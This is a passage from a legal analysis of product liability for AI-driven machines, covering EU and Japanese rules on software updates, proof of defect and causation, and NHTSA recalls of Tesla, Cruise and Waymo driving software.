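The old directive will matter for years because it still governs products that were already on the market when the new one began to apply. A taxi company could have two identical cars running the same software, one in service since November 2026 and the other since January 2027. If both hit pedestrians on the same day, different laws would apply. The company might argue that the old rules also cover every later update to the November car. A claimant could reply that the new directive treats software as a product, so an update first supplied in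 2027 is a new product even if the car is not.

### Updates and the maker's control

Product liability traditionally judges a product as it was when it left the maker's control. This is fair to a ladder maker, who cannot stop the buyer from leaving the ladder out in the rain. But a company that can rewrite a car's driving software overnight keeps some control over the car after selling it.

The directive therefore extends the relevant period for as long as the manufacturer keeps control. A manufacturer has control if it supplies updates, authorises or consents to someone else supplying them, or merely can supply them, itself or through another company. For a driverless taxi that receives updates throughout its working life, the natural reading is that the court should judge the car as it was on the day it crashed.

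Article 11 contains a defence for defects that probably arose after the product went on the market, but largely withdraws it for software. A maker cannot use the defence if the defect comes from something within its control, including:

- software, with its updates and upgrades
- a missing update that was necessary to maintain safety
- a digital service that the product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data
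- a substantial modification of the product

Suppose the taxi has no fault in January, an update in February makes it brake later, and it hits someone in March. The company cannot avoid liability by proving that the taxi was sound in January. It also cannot rely on having left the software unchanged if engineers discover in February that the taxi fails to detect pedestrians in heavy rain.

The result changes if someone else alters the car without the company's consent. If a dealer buys used cars, rewrites their braking software and sells them, the dealer may count as the manufacturer, depending on whether the modification was substantial. Where product safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the change must affect the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard or increase or change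 the nature of an existing one.

That definition also affects how long the maker's liability lasts. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, even if the maker is still updating it, but a substantial modification starts a new period. An unplanned upgrade that turned a driver-assistance system into a driverless one could restart the ten years. If the maker had planned and assessed the upgrade before selling the car, the period might not restart, and claims could expire only a few years after the car became driverless.

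### Products that learn by themselves

For most driving software, the company collects data from the fleet, trains a new model and sends it out as an ordinary update. The software does not retrain itself on the road. Some machines do change during use, such as METI's map-updating robot, which drove into a door that was normally open.

Under the directive, courts are to consider the effect of such learning. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The robot's maker therefore could not escape liability simply by arguing that it had never taught the robot to drive into doors.

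The maker's position is better if the robot learns only from the customer's building and the maker cannot update it. The robot has then left the maker's control, and the maker could argue that the defect arose later, inside the warehouse. The customer could reply that the original design was defective because it let the robot treat a door as open without checking. This reply is convincing when a simple safeguard, such as a rule that the robot's sensors always override the map, would have limited what the robot could learn. It is weaker if the customer deliberately taught the robot to ignore obstacles.

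### METI's study group on faulty updates

Japanese law has no equivalent of the directive's rules on control. Under the Product Liability Act, the relevant time is delivery, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) concludes that makers therefore do not appear to incur product liability for problems caused by later updates. METI's study group was less certain. It considered a version of the warehouse robot case in which the robot was sound at delivery and an update introduced the bug that makes it miscalculate its stopping distance.

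The injured worker can still sue the maker for negligence, but may not know what went wrong, because the maker and the warehouse hold most of the evidence. In a product liability claim, the worker would not have to prove carelessness.

Some in the group argued that a faulty update counts only if the robot already had a latent defect at delivery that made an update necessary. They rely on the ordinary meaning of delivery in the Civil Code, the handing over of a physical thing. On this reading, the scope of the Act has a clear limit, and the maker knows on the day of delivery what it may be liable for.

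The opposing view was that courts may consider everything up to the last update, provided that both sides expected updates when the robot changed hands. The maker performs the updates, and each one replaces the internal structure that governs the robot's behaviour, so the maker in effect delivers that structure again. The difficulty is that downloading a file does not involve handing over a movable object.

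METI records another suggestion in a footnote, that delivery should count as continuing for as long as the customer uses the robot. Under this suggestion, if accident data showed at some point that the robots were not safe enough and the maker failed to update them, they would be defective from then on, with no need to prove negligence.

The table shows whether the injured worker could base a product liability claim on what happened after delivery, under each of the three views and under the European directive.

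| What happened after delivery | Latent at delivery | Up to the last update | Continuous delivery | European directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound robot received an update for faster routes, which introduced the bug | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robot with an original defect received an update to correct it, which introduced the bug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accident data revealed a new safety problem and the maker sent no update | No, unless the defect was there at delivery | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the update was necessary to maintain safety |

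Under the first view, the first two rows have different outcomes, which is odd because the bug and the injury are the same. The worker's claim depends on why the maker sent the update, so a maker that updates a safe robot to increase sales is better protected than one trying to fix a danger. Considering everything up to the last update removes that distinction, though it may give the maker a reason to stop updating early.

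The continuous delivery view also covers missing updates, but it requires the loosest reading of the statute. The Act's ten-year limit on claims also runs from delivery, and if delivery never ends, it is unclear when the limit would start. A court could avoid this problem by treating each update as a separate delivery of the parts it changed. METI does not choose between the views, although it thinks AI products that depend on updates increasingly need a flexible interpretation of "delivery".

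### The development risk defence

The development risk defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect at the time. METI explains that "knowledge" in the Japanese Act means everything society knows that could affect whether the product is defective, so a maker cannot rely on its own ignorance. If a university has published a method that would have revealed the problem, the defence fails even if the maker's engineers never read the paper.

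The European version depends on what was known when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Suppose researchers discover in June 2027 that a common type of camera fails under a new kind of street lamp. The maker of a car that entered service in January might have the defence for a crash in May. It should not have the defence for a crash in August if it can still update the car, because the danger is known by then. The maker could use the word "or" to argue that only knowledge in January matters, but that would be hard to reconcile with the rule that makers must supply necessary safety updates.

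The defence will not be available everywhere in Europe. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude it if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exclusions for particular categories of product, if these are proportionate and justified by the public interest. A state could therefore require makers of driverless cars to bear the risk of unknown defects.

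No Japanese court has yet accepted the defence, but METI thinks one might do so for AI because the technology is inherently uncertain. The argument for applying it to a trained model is that developers cannot test every situation or find the model's mistakes by reading its parameters. When a car suddenly brakes for a shadow that resembles a fallen tree, perhaps no engineer in the world could have predicted it. Holding the maker liable then gives it no useful guidance on what to do differently, and may discourage companies from selling a product that is safer overall.

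Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how precisely the court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody knew that a particular model would mistake a particular shadow for a tree, but makers do know that image recognition has trouble with unusual shapes. If the court treats that general weakness as the defect, the defence should fail, as it did in the Tokyo case about the poisonous fish.

The defence also depends on whether the defect could be discovered, which is easier to show than that anyone expected it. Suppose engineers replay the crash in the simulator they had before the sale, and the model makes the same mistake. They had a tool that could have revealed the problem but had not tried that scenario. The maker would say that the simulator could run billions of scenarios and nobody had a reason to choose this one. That reply deserves some weight, because otherwise almost any failure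 that engineers can reproduce would count as discoverable. It deserves much less if a systematic search would have found many similar mistakes.

A court that accepted the argument from unpredictability too readily would excuse the makers who understand their products least. A company could train a large model to do all the driving, add few safeguards, and then argue that no one could have predicted the model's mistakes. The directive's preamble is meant to counter this kind of argument, but a preamble only guides interpretation and cannot remove a defence that article 11 provides.

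The defence fits better when the kind of failure is new to science. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. If a company had sold a car with such a network in 2011 and a change of this kind had caused a crash, it could have argued that researchers did not yet know the danger existed. A company selling a car today cannot argue this, because although it may not know which changes would fool its own model, it knows that such changes exist and could add a second sensor that does not depend on the image.

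## Proving the defect and its link to the injury

The maker has to prove the development risk defence, but in Japan and under the new European directive, the injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. METI expects defects to be difficult to prove in AI cases, because the evidence is technical and often only the companies that develop, supply or use the system have it.

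### Who has the records

Proving a defect can depend heavily on one file, as a fatal crash in Florida shows. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a stop sign at about 62 mph while its driver reached for a phone. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend (Ifeng, *Three State Attorneys General Ask Court to Overturn the Tesla Verdict*, 2026). Electrek (2025), which read the trial transcripts, reports that the car sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's server within about three minutes.

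The claimants spent years trying to get that snapshot. An investigator took a thumb drive to a Tesla service centre, but the technician who filled it told him the data was corrupted, according to the Washington Post's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. In 2024 the claimants' lawyers recovered the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol, and a self-described hacker working for them found the data on a chip. The Spokesman-Review's version of the story reports that Tesla later told the court the data had been on its own servers all along. Electrek accuses Tesla of withholding evidence, while Tesla has said it produced similar data in other lawsuits. The jury held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and the driver 67%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

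After the verdict, Philip Koopman advised making sure that nobody touches the car's computer. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), he explains that a small memory card behind the dashboard can hold data going back to the day the owner bought the car. The data can be extracted, but the process is slow because Tesla uses its own format. Lawyers can justify the expense when someone has died, but hardly when the injury is as minor as a broken wrist.

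A claimant in Japan can ask the court to order the other side to produce documents. If that party refuses, or destroys a document to obstruct the claimant, the court may accept what the claimant alleges about the document's contents. When other evidence would be extremely hard to find, the court may also accept as true the fact the claimant wanted to prove with the document. These sanctions apply only to parties in the lawsuit. If the injured warehouse worker sues only the employer and the robot's maker refuses to produce its test records, the maker risks only a fine.

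METI expects most disputes over orders to disclose documents to concern trade secrets. The court weighs the harm that disclosure would do to the company against the importance of the document to the case. Some members of METI's study group worried that companies would pay claimants rather than disclose, which would prevent others from learning what had gone wrong. The group suggested that regulators might need to collect safety information separately.

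Companies can also lack evidence against each other. Hirano points out that a manufacturer held liable for a product containing another company's AI may be unable to recover the damages from the supplier because it cannot prove that the AI was at fault.

### Replaying the accident

For a driverless car, the most useful records are the sensor data, the software's intermediate outputs and the commands it sent to the brakes and steering. The claimant also needs the exact software version the car was running when it crashed, because testing a later version shows little about that one. Training and test records can show that the maker knew its model often missed half-hidden children, or had already built a version that missed fewer, but they do not show that this weakness caused the accident.

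An expert with the sensor data and the right version of the software can replay the accident by feeding the data back into the software. If it makes the same decisions, the expert can follow them step by step to find out whether it failed to detect the pedestrian, predicted the wrong path or delayed the brakes. If it behaves differently, the software may still have been at fault, because the car may have stored only part of what its sensors measured, or its computer may have processed the data with slightly different timing during the accident.

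The expert can then change one thing, such as the braking threshold, and run the recording again. This shows reliably whether the altered software would have triggered the brakes sooner. Later events are less certain, because the recording shows the road from the real car's position. If the altered car braked at 7 m/s² while the real car continued at a constant speed, it would be 0.9 metres behind the real car after half a second and 3.5 metres behind after one second. Its cameras would have had a different view, and the pedestrian might have reacted differently.

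From that point the expert needs a simulation. Braking distance depends on fairly simple physics, so the result is convincing if the car only had to stop in its lane. It is much less convincing if the proposed software would have swerved, because the expert then has to guess what the pedestrian and the driver in the next lane would have done.

In METI's first warehouse collision, the program underestimates the robot's stopping distance, so an expert can correct the calculation and check whether the robot would have stopped before reaching the worker. The collision caused by dirty sensors is harder to reconstruct, because someone would have to establish how dirty the sensors were that day and how cleaner ones would have responded.

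A replay of the Santa Monica accident at different approach speeds is fairer if the girl appears at the same distance from the car each time. If everyone else's timing is kept fixed instead, changing the speed also changes when the car reaches her. Had the car driven the previous 100 metres at 15 mph instead of 17, it would have arrived 1.8 seconds later, and the girl might already have crossed. At 19 mph it would have arrived 1.4 seconds earlier and might have passed before she stepped out, so the replay could appear to prove that driving faster would have prevented the accident. Keeping the distance the same avoids this error, because a lower speed is safer when it leaves the car more room to stop.

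### Japan's presumption of defect

A claimant without such records may be able to rely on a presumption. Japanese courts have sometimes accepted that a product was defective once the claimant proved that they were using it normally and that something abnormal happened and caused the harm. The claimant does not have to identify the faulty part. METI cites high court judgments from 2010 and 2013. The reasoning resembles the American malfunction rule.

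METI thinks the presumption could apply to autonomous machines. A robot is probably in ordinary use if its owner has, in all important respects, used it where and how the maker specified. Abnormal behaviour is harder to identify. A robot that suddenly starts moving dangerously for no apparent reason is an easy case. But if several things in the surroundings might explain the movement, METI thinks a court might require the victim to prove that the movement departed from the intended design. The victim would then need the documents that the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

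Probability theory explains why varied behaviour weakens the presumption. An event is evidence of a defect only if defective products produce it more often than sound ones do:

odds of a defect after the event = odds before × (chance of the event if defective ÷ chance if sound)

Suppose one machine model in 100 has a design defect, so the odds of a defect start at 1 to 99. A factory arm that follows a fixed path has a 10% chance each year of swinging outside it if the design is defective, and a 1 in 100,000 chance if the design is sound. If an arm swings outside its path, the odds of a defect are multiplied by 10,000 and the probability rises to 99%. Suppose also that a mobile robot has a 10% chance each year of braking late for someone if its design is defective, and a 5% chance if the design is sound, because people sometimes step out too close for any robot to stop. Late braking only doubles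 the odds of a defect, so the probability rises from 1% to 2%.

More detail about the event can restore some of its value as evidence. A robot without a defect would very rarely brake late for a worker who had been standing in full view for five seconds. But the claimant usually needs the log to prove those five seconds, so the presumption helps people without records least.

*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) disputes the view that existing negligence and defect law cannot handle robot crashes. One of its examples is a December 2017 crash in San Francisco involving an automated car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, that was changing lanes at 12 mph. Casey's optimism is reasonable for an accident like that if the car recorded where everyone was, since a court can judge a lane change without understanding the software. It is less convincing when the dispute is about how a trained model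 classified a half-hidden child.

Japanese courts have other ways to help claimants, mostly developed in medical and environmental cases. In 1964 the Supreme Court found a doctor negligent over an infected injection without deciding whether the instruments, the doctor's hands or the patient's skin had been badly disinfected. By analogy, a court might find that either a robot's sensor or its software was defective without deciding which. In a 1994 case about a barrage on the Nagara River, a district court required the defendant to show first that the structure was safe, because the defendant held the safety documents. METI warns that these departures from the ordinary burden of proof are exceptional and that courts cannot simply apply them to AI. METI would consider them mainly where life or health is at stake and the uncertainty is great.

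### Disclosure and presumptions in the European directive

Under article 9 of the new European Union directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees documents or attends hearings. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a taxi company might not satisfy the court by handing over a disk of unlabelled sensor data. According to the preamble, the defendant may have to create a new document by compiling the evidence it has.

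Defendants can also request evidence from claimants, and national law still governs matters such as disclosure by third parties. Article 10 sets out when the court must presume a defect or a causal link. The last column below shows how each rule applies to driverless cars.

| Article | What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect | A taxi company withholds the sensor log |
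| 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The car breaks a braking rule meant to protect pedestrians |
| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect | The car accelerates into a wall in daylight |
| 10(3) | The product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect | Causal link | A car known to brake late for pedestrians hits one |
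| 10(4) | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two was too difficult to prove | A trained model may have missed a half-hidden child |

The first rule would have mattered in a case like the one against Tesla, because a company that says it has no data when the data is on its server would face a presumption of defect. Under the preamble, a product that lacks legally required recording equipment also counts as breaking safety rules, so a maker cannot improve its position by leaving that equipment out.

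The "obvious malfunction" test has the same weakness as Japan's "abnormal event" test. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in foreseeable use, but a car that brakes from 17 to 6 mph and still hits a child has not obviously malfunctioned.

Article 10(4) is the most important rule for trained models. The preamble lists machine learning among the technologies that can make a case excessively difficult to prove. The claimant must argue that this difficulty exists but need not prove it or explain how the AI works. The claimant then has to show only that a defect is "likely" for the court to presume it, whereas many national courts normally require a high degree of probability. The defendant can rebut this presumption and all the others.

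Article 10(4) makes the facts easier to prove, but it does not define how safe the car had to be. If both sides agree that the car approached at 17 mph and disagree about whether that was too fast, the claimant has no technical difficulty that the rule could relieve. The rule is most useful once the court has settled the safety standard and the remaining uncertainty is about what happened inside the software.

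One successful claim may also make later ones easier. The preamble says a court should be able to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This passage concerns products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices. If courts applied it to driving software, one judgment about a version could affect every car running that version, though each victim would still need to show a link between the defect and their own accident.

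### When the defect is only a higher accident rate

Under some tests of defect, it is fairly simple to prove that the defect caused the injury. If a court finds a car defective because a careful driver would have avoided the accident, it has already found that better driving would have prevented the injury. The same is true if the claimant proves that a car with a particular alternative design would have stopped in time. The statistical approach separates defect from causation. Fujita asks what should happen if a claimant proves that a program was not safe enough overall but cannot prove that a sufficiently safe one would have avoided this accident.

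METI cites an example from Geistfeld. A maker skips necessary testing and sells cars that have 3 collisions in every 10,000 trips, of which one is an extra collision due to a faulty design. Over 30,000 trips there are 9 collisions, and about 6 would have happened anyway. If nothing distinguishes one collision from another, the chance that the fault caused any particular one is

(3 − 1 × 2) / 3 = 1/3

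If the collision rate is *a* with the fault and *b* without it, the chance that the fault caused a given collision is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A claimant who must show that the fault more likely than not caused the collision will therefore lose unless *a* is more than twice *b*. In Geistfeld's example all nine claimants lose, although the fault injured about three of them. They would also lose in Japan, where the Supreme Court held in 1975 that causation requires "a high degree of probability", though not scientific certainty.

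METI gives the example of an inspection system that looks for foreign objects in products. The business should have used a system that detects 90% of them, but the one it used detects 70%. The system misses an object that a reasonable person would have noticed, and someone is hurt. Out of 100 objects, the required system would miss 10 and the actual one would miss 30. If the 10 objects the required system would miss are all among those 30, it would have caught the other 20, so the chance that it would have prevented this injury is two-thirds. That meets a "more likely than not" standard, but probably not Japan's higher one.

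The two-thirds figure is a minimum, because the systems may miss different objects. If their errors are independent, the better system would catch 90% of the 30, or 27. If the two systems miss none of the same objects, it would catch all 30. The one-third in Geistfeld's example is also a minimum, because a sound program might avoid some of the other collisions and have different ones of its own. A defendant will argue that the errors overlap completely. An expert can check this by running both systems on the same test images.

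If the business kept the image of the missed object, the expert can run it through several systems that meet the 90% standard. If nearly all of them detect the object, the claimant has evidence about this injury and no longer depends on the average. METI's detail that a reasonable person would have noticed the object also supports the claimant, since such an object is probably easier than most for a good system to detect.

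Even without a replay, the circumstances of a collision can change the odds that the fault caused it. Suppose the 3 extra collisions in Geistfeld's example all happened in heavy rain, along with only 1 of the other 6. The chance that the fault caused a given collision is then 3 in 4 in heavy rain and zero on a dry road. METI cites a 1969 Supreme Court judgment that combined evidence in this way. The court accepted that X-rays had caused a patient's skin cancer, based on the statistical correlation, the dose and timing, and the cancer's appearance only where the patient had been irradiated.

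If the claimant faces excessive difficulty, a two-thirds chance should count as "likely" under the European presumption in article 10(4), but the one-third chance in Geistfeld's example should not. Article 10(3) would not clearly help in that example either. According to the preamble, the defect must typically cause that kind of damage, judged mainly by similar cases, and two-thirds of the similar collisions were unrelated to the fault.

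### Damages in proportion to the probability

Courts could avoid these all-or-nothing results by awarding each claimant a share of the loss equal to the probability that the fault caused it. Suppose every collision in Geistfeld's example and every missed object in METI's causes one injury, with a loss of ¥10 million. The table uses the minimum probabilities of one-third and two-thirds.

| | Geistfeld's 9 collisions | METI's 30 missed objects |
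|---|---|---|
| Harm due to the fault | ¥30 million | ¥200 million |
| Damages under "more likely than not" | Nothing | ¥300 million |
| Damages under "a high degree of probability" | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Proportional damages | ¥30 million | ¥200 million |

Only proportional damages match the harm the company caused in both examples, and so give it the right financial incentive to prevent that harm. Under the "more likely than not" standard, the company pays nothing in one example and 1.5 times the harm it caused in the other. Under Japan's standard, it would probably pay nothing in either.

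Japanese courts have awarded damages of this kind for Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning caused by industrial pollution. In 1992 the Tokyo District Court considered people whose applications for official recognition as victims had failed. Of 71 rejected applicants whom doctors examined after death, 19, or 27%, had had the disease. The court thought it unfair to make claimants bear the whole burden of medicine's limits, so it took the probability of disease into account when setting the award. In 1994 the Osaka District Court used symptoms to assign claimants who did not meet the official criteria a probability of 40%, 30%, 20% or 15%, then multiplied a base sum by that figure.

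METI doubts that these judgments will carry over widely to AI, because they depended on pollution and on the limits of medical knowledge. A court would still need a reasonable way to estimate the probability that an AI's output caused the harm. This can be hard, as the rain example shows. The probability is one-third across all nine collisions, but three-quarters or zero when the court groups them by weather. Each side will look for the grouping that suits it, and a small fleet may not have enough accidents to test either grouping.

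Proportional damages also pay each claimant the wrong amount, even though the total is right. In Geistfeld's example, the three people injured by the fault receive a third of their losses, and the other six are paid for collisions that would have happened anyway. Nine lawsuits to collect ¥30 million may cost more than they are worth. A company with a damaging log might also prefer to lose it and pay a third of the claim. Courts should therefore insist on the log and a replay before they resort to proportional damages, and should not reduce a claimant's damages if the defendant destroyed the evidence.

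Some members of METI's study group would still not rule out proportional damages when statistics are the only evidence. That seems right if the records never existed and the maker was not at fault for that. Japanese medical law has another compromise, a smaller award for distress when a doctor's mistake deprived the patient of a substantial chance of survival. METI would extend it only with caution, because a court must be able to identify some other serious interest that the victim lost.

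Strict liability would make the calculation unnecessary, since the maker in Geistfeld's example would pay for all nine collisions. According to the abstract that Robinette reproduces, many scholars favour strict liability because they think AI is so opaque that defects are impossible to prove. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) accepts that it might reduce risk where proof is difficult, but still objects to its insurance cost.

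## What regulators and courts have decided about driving software

Most official decisions about driving software have come from safety recalls rather than lawsuits. A recall doesn't require an injured claimant or proof of what caused a particular accident, so a regulator can act on behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. The lawsuits have mostly concerned driver assistance, where a person was supposed to be watching the road.

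### Defects in American safety law

A 1966 federal law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety. NHTSA can also order a recall after its own investigation. The law describes a defect loosely, as including any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. It defines vehicle safety as protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death and injury.

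In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. Whether the number is significant depends on the failure rate, how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety. This test works for wheels because anyone can see when one has broken. Before a court can count a driving program's failures, it has to decide which of the program's choices were failures, and that requires the same standard that is missing in product liability.

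A recall obliges the maker to fix every vehicle with the defect for free, but it compensates nobody. A civil claim concerns one injury and its cause, so cars that illegally pass school buses without hitting anyone can justify a recall but not an injury claim. A maker can also lose in court without having recalled its cars, because the Act preserves liability under state law even for vehicles that meet every federal standard.

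NHTSA seldom has to rule on whether a defect exists. Usually the manufacturer decides to recall its vehicles, files a report and receives a letter of acknowledgement. The reports mainly show the company's reasoning, and a company may file one just to end an investigation. Recalls are also unusually cheap for Waymo, which owns all its cars and can update them without having to notify other owners. A recall of driving software is therefore fairly weak evidence that a court would find the same software defective.

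### Recalls of driving software

The table lists the main examples. All but the first concern cars that were driving themselves.

| Maker and date | Vehicles | What the software did | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, early 2022 | 53,822 | Rolled slowly through some stop signs | No crashes | Tesla switched the feature off |
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | Tried to pull over after a crash when it should have stayed still | One serious injury | Software update |
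| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for school buses, then set off too early | 12 police citations, no collisions | Software update, installed before the recall |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | One car entered a flooded road | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final fix is ready |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | At least 13 | Limits on freeway driving, then a software update |
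| Waymo, November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes; did not stay stopped for police hand signals | No reported collisions in the closed lanes | Fix for the closed lanes still in development |

Tesla's recall is the clearest case of a maker intending the behaviour. A test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which a driver still had to supervise, could cross an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, but only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. This was illegal, and Tesla disabled the behaviour after two meetings with NHTSA. Many human drivers also roll through stops, and Tesla knew of no crash, so the software would have passed a test based on the maker's intent, the accident record or the average driver.

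Cruise's recall followed the San Francisco accident in which its car dragged a pedestrian to the roadside. The software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car and pulled over, as it was programmed to do after such a collision. Cruise estimated that, without an update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or 0.01 to 0.1 times per million miles. Waymo's baseline for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so this failure alone would have caused at most about half as many serious injuries as human drivers do. The comparison is rough because Waymo's baseline covers other cities and years, but it suggests that a good fleet average could have hidden the problem. Cruise still recalled the cars, after California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless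 permits because it considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of withholding information about the accident.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains why the company's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus and moved off.

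This explanation makes it hard to use the maker's intent as a test. Waymo intended its cars both to avoid obstructing buses and to wait, but it did not intend what happened when the two aims conflicted.

A claimant would find it easier to show that a better design was feasible. Waymo reports that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so the previous version could serve as the alternative, at least for this fault. The company's engineers identified the cause in October and had updated the whole fleet by 17 November, less than two months after the first known event.

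Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. It does not give the figures, but it still chose a recall. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The company was in effect accepting that a good overall record does not excuse a particular kind of mistake.

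The update may not have fixed the problem. The NTSB is investigating incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after Waymo finished installing the update. In November, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

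The rate of Waymo school bus incidents could have fallen sharply after the software fix, even though NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came afterward. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished the update, and NHTSA opened its query about 50 weeks after that. If there were 100 incidents over the whole period, 40 before the update was complete and 60 after, the rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.2 while the fleet was growing. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that its cars have had no citations since March.

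Whether a lower rate is good enough depends on the standard. NHTSA might take a statistical approach and compare the remaining incidents with how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but each incident is still a violation under traffic law. NHTSA is examining what caused the later incidents and whether the update was adequate, so it is at least doing more than comparing their number with human drivers' record.

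### Floods and closed lanes

Waymo's floodwater recall followed a single event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo decided on a recall four days later. Its fleet had driven more than 170 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, so one such event would hardly change an accident rate.

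The car detected the danger but responded poorly, much as the Uber car in Tempe did when it suppressed its own braking. A court that compared the car with a human driver would probably ask whether a careful driver would have stopped before the water.

Waymo also accepted that there was a defect before it had a technical solution. On the day of the event, it in effect narrowed the operational design domain by stopping its cars from operating at times and in places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA acknowledged the recall but asked Waymo to describe the missing final remedy. The episode supports treating a limit on where a machine operates as an alternative design, even when nobody yet knows how to improve the software.

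According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Engineers would treat failing to recognise the zone as a limit on performance, and giving it too little weight as a flaw in how the program ranks dangers. The recall report does not have to separate the two, because the behaviour is dangerous either way and the update addressed both. This gives recall law a practical advantage over a civil test that depends on calling something a bug. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May events, began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway service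 on 25 June.

Similar behaviour returned within months. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in an online collection of incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that three Waymo cars had separately driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass a California Highway Patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways.

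Waymo filed its two November recalls within days of California's freeway ban (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo says the circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane are unusual. No one reported a collision or an injury, but the state evidently did not think it had to wait for one before acting.

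In most of these recalls, the software broke a traffic rule or ignored a barrier, signal or danger that any competent driver would have respected. The maker could address this by changing the program or keeping the cars away from the situation. None of the recalls rests on a finding that the fleet was more dangerous overall than human drivers. Of the proposed tests, the individual approach matches these recalls most closely, but applied to a type of situation instead of one accident.

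The Santa Monica crash is harder to fit into this pattern. The car was below the speed limit, and no barrier or signal required it to stop. To find a defect there, NHTSA would have to decide how cautious a car should be when the law leaves the speed to the driver's judgement, which no recall so far has settled.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The most important American verdict concerns a 2019 Florida crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon while the driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. In June 2025, Beth Bloom, a federal trial judge in southern Florida, decided which claims a jury could hear. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence in detail.

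Autopilot limited itself to 45 mph on that road, but McGee had exceeded that by pressing the accelerator. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but did not brake or sound a warning for any of them. The claimants disputed Tesla's argument that McGee had overridden the automatic braking by accelerating. McGee admitted that he would have seen the signs if he had looked up.

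The claimants' experts proposed several design defects:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The manual said that its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere.
- The car checked whether drivers were paying attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. A camera watching the driver's face would have been more effective.
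- The car detected the obstacles and did nothing about them.

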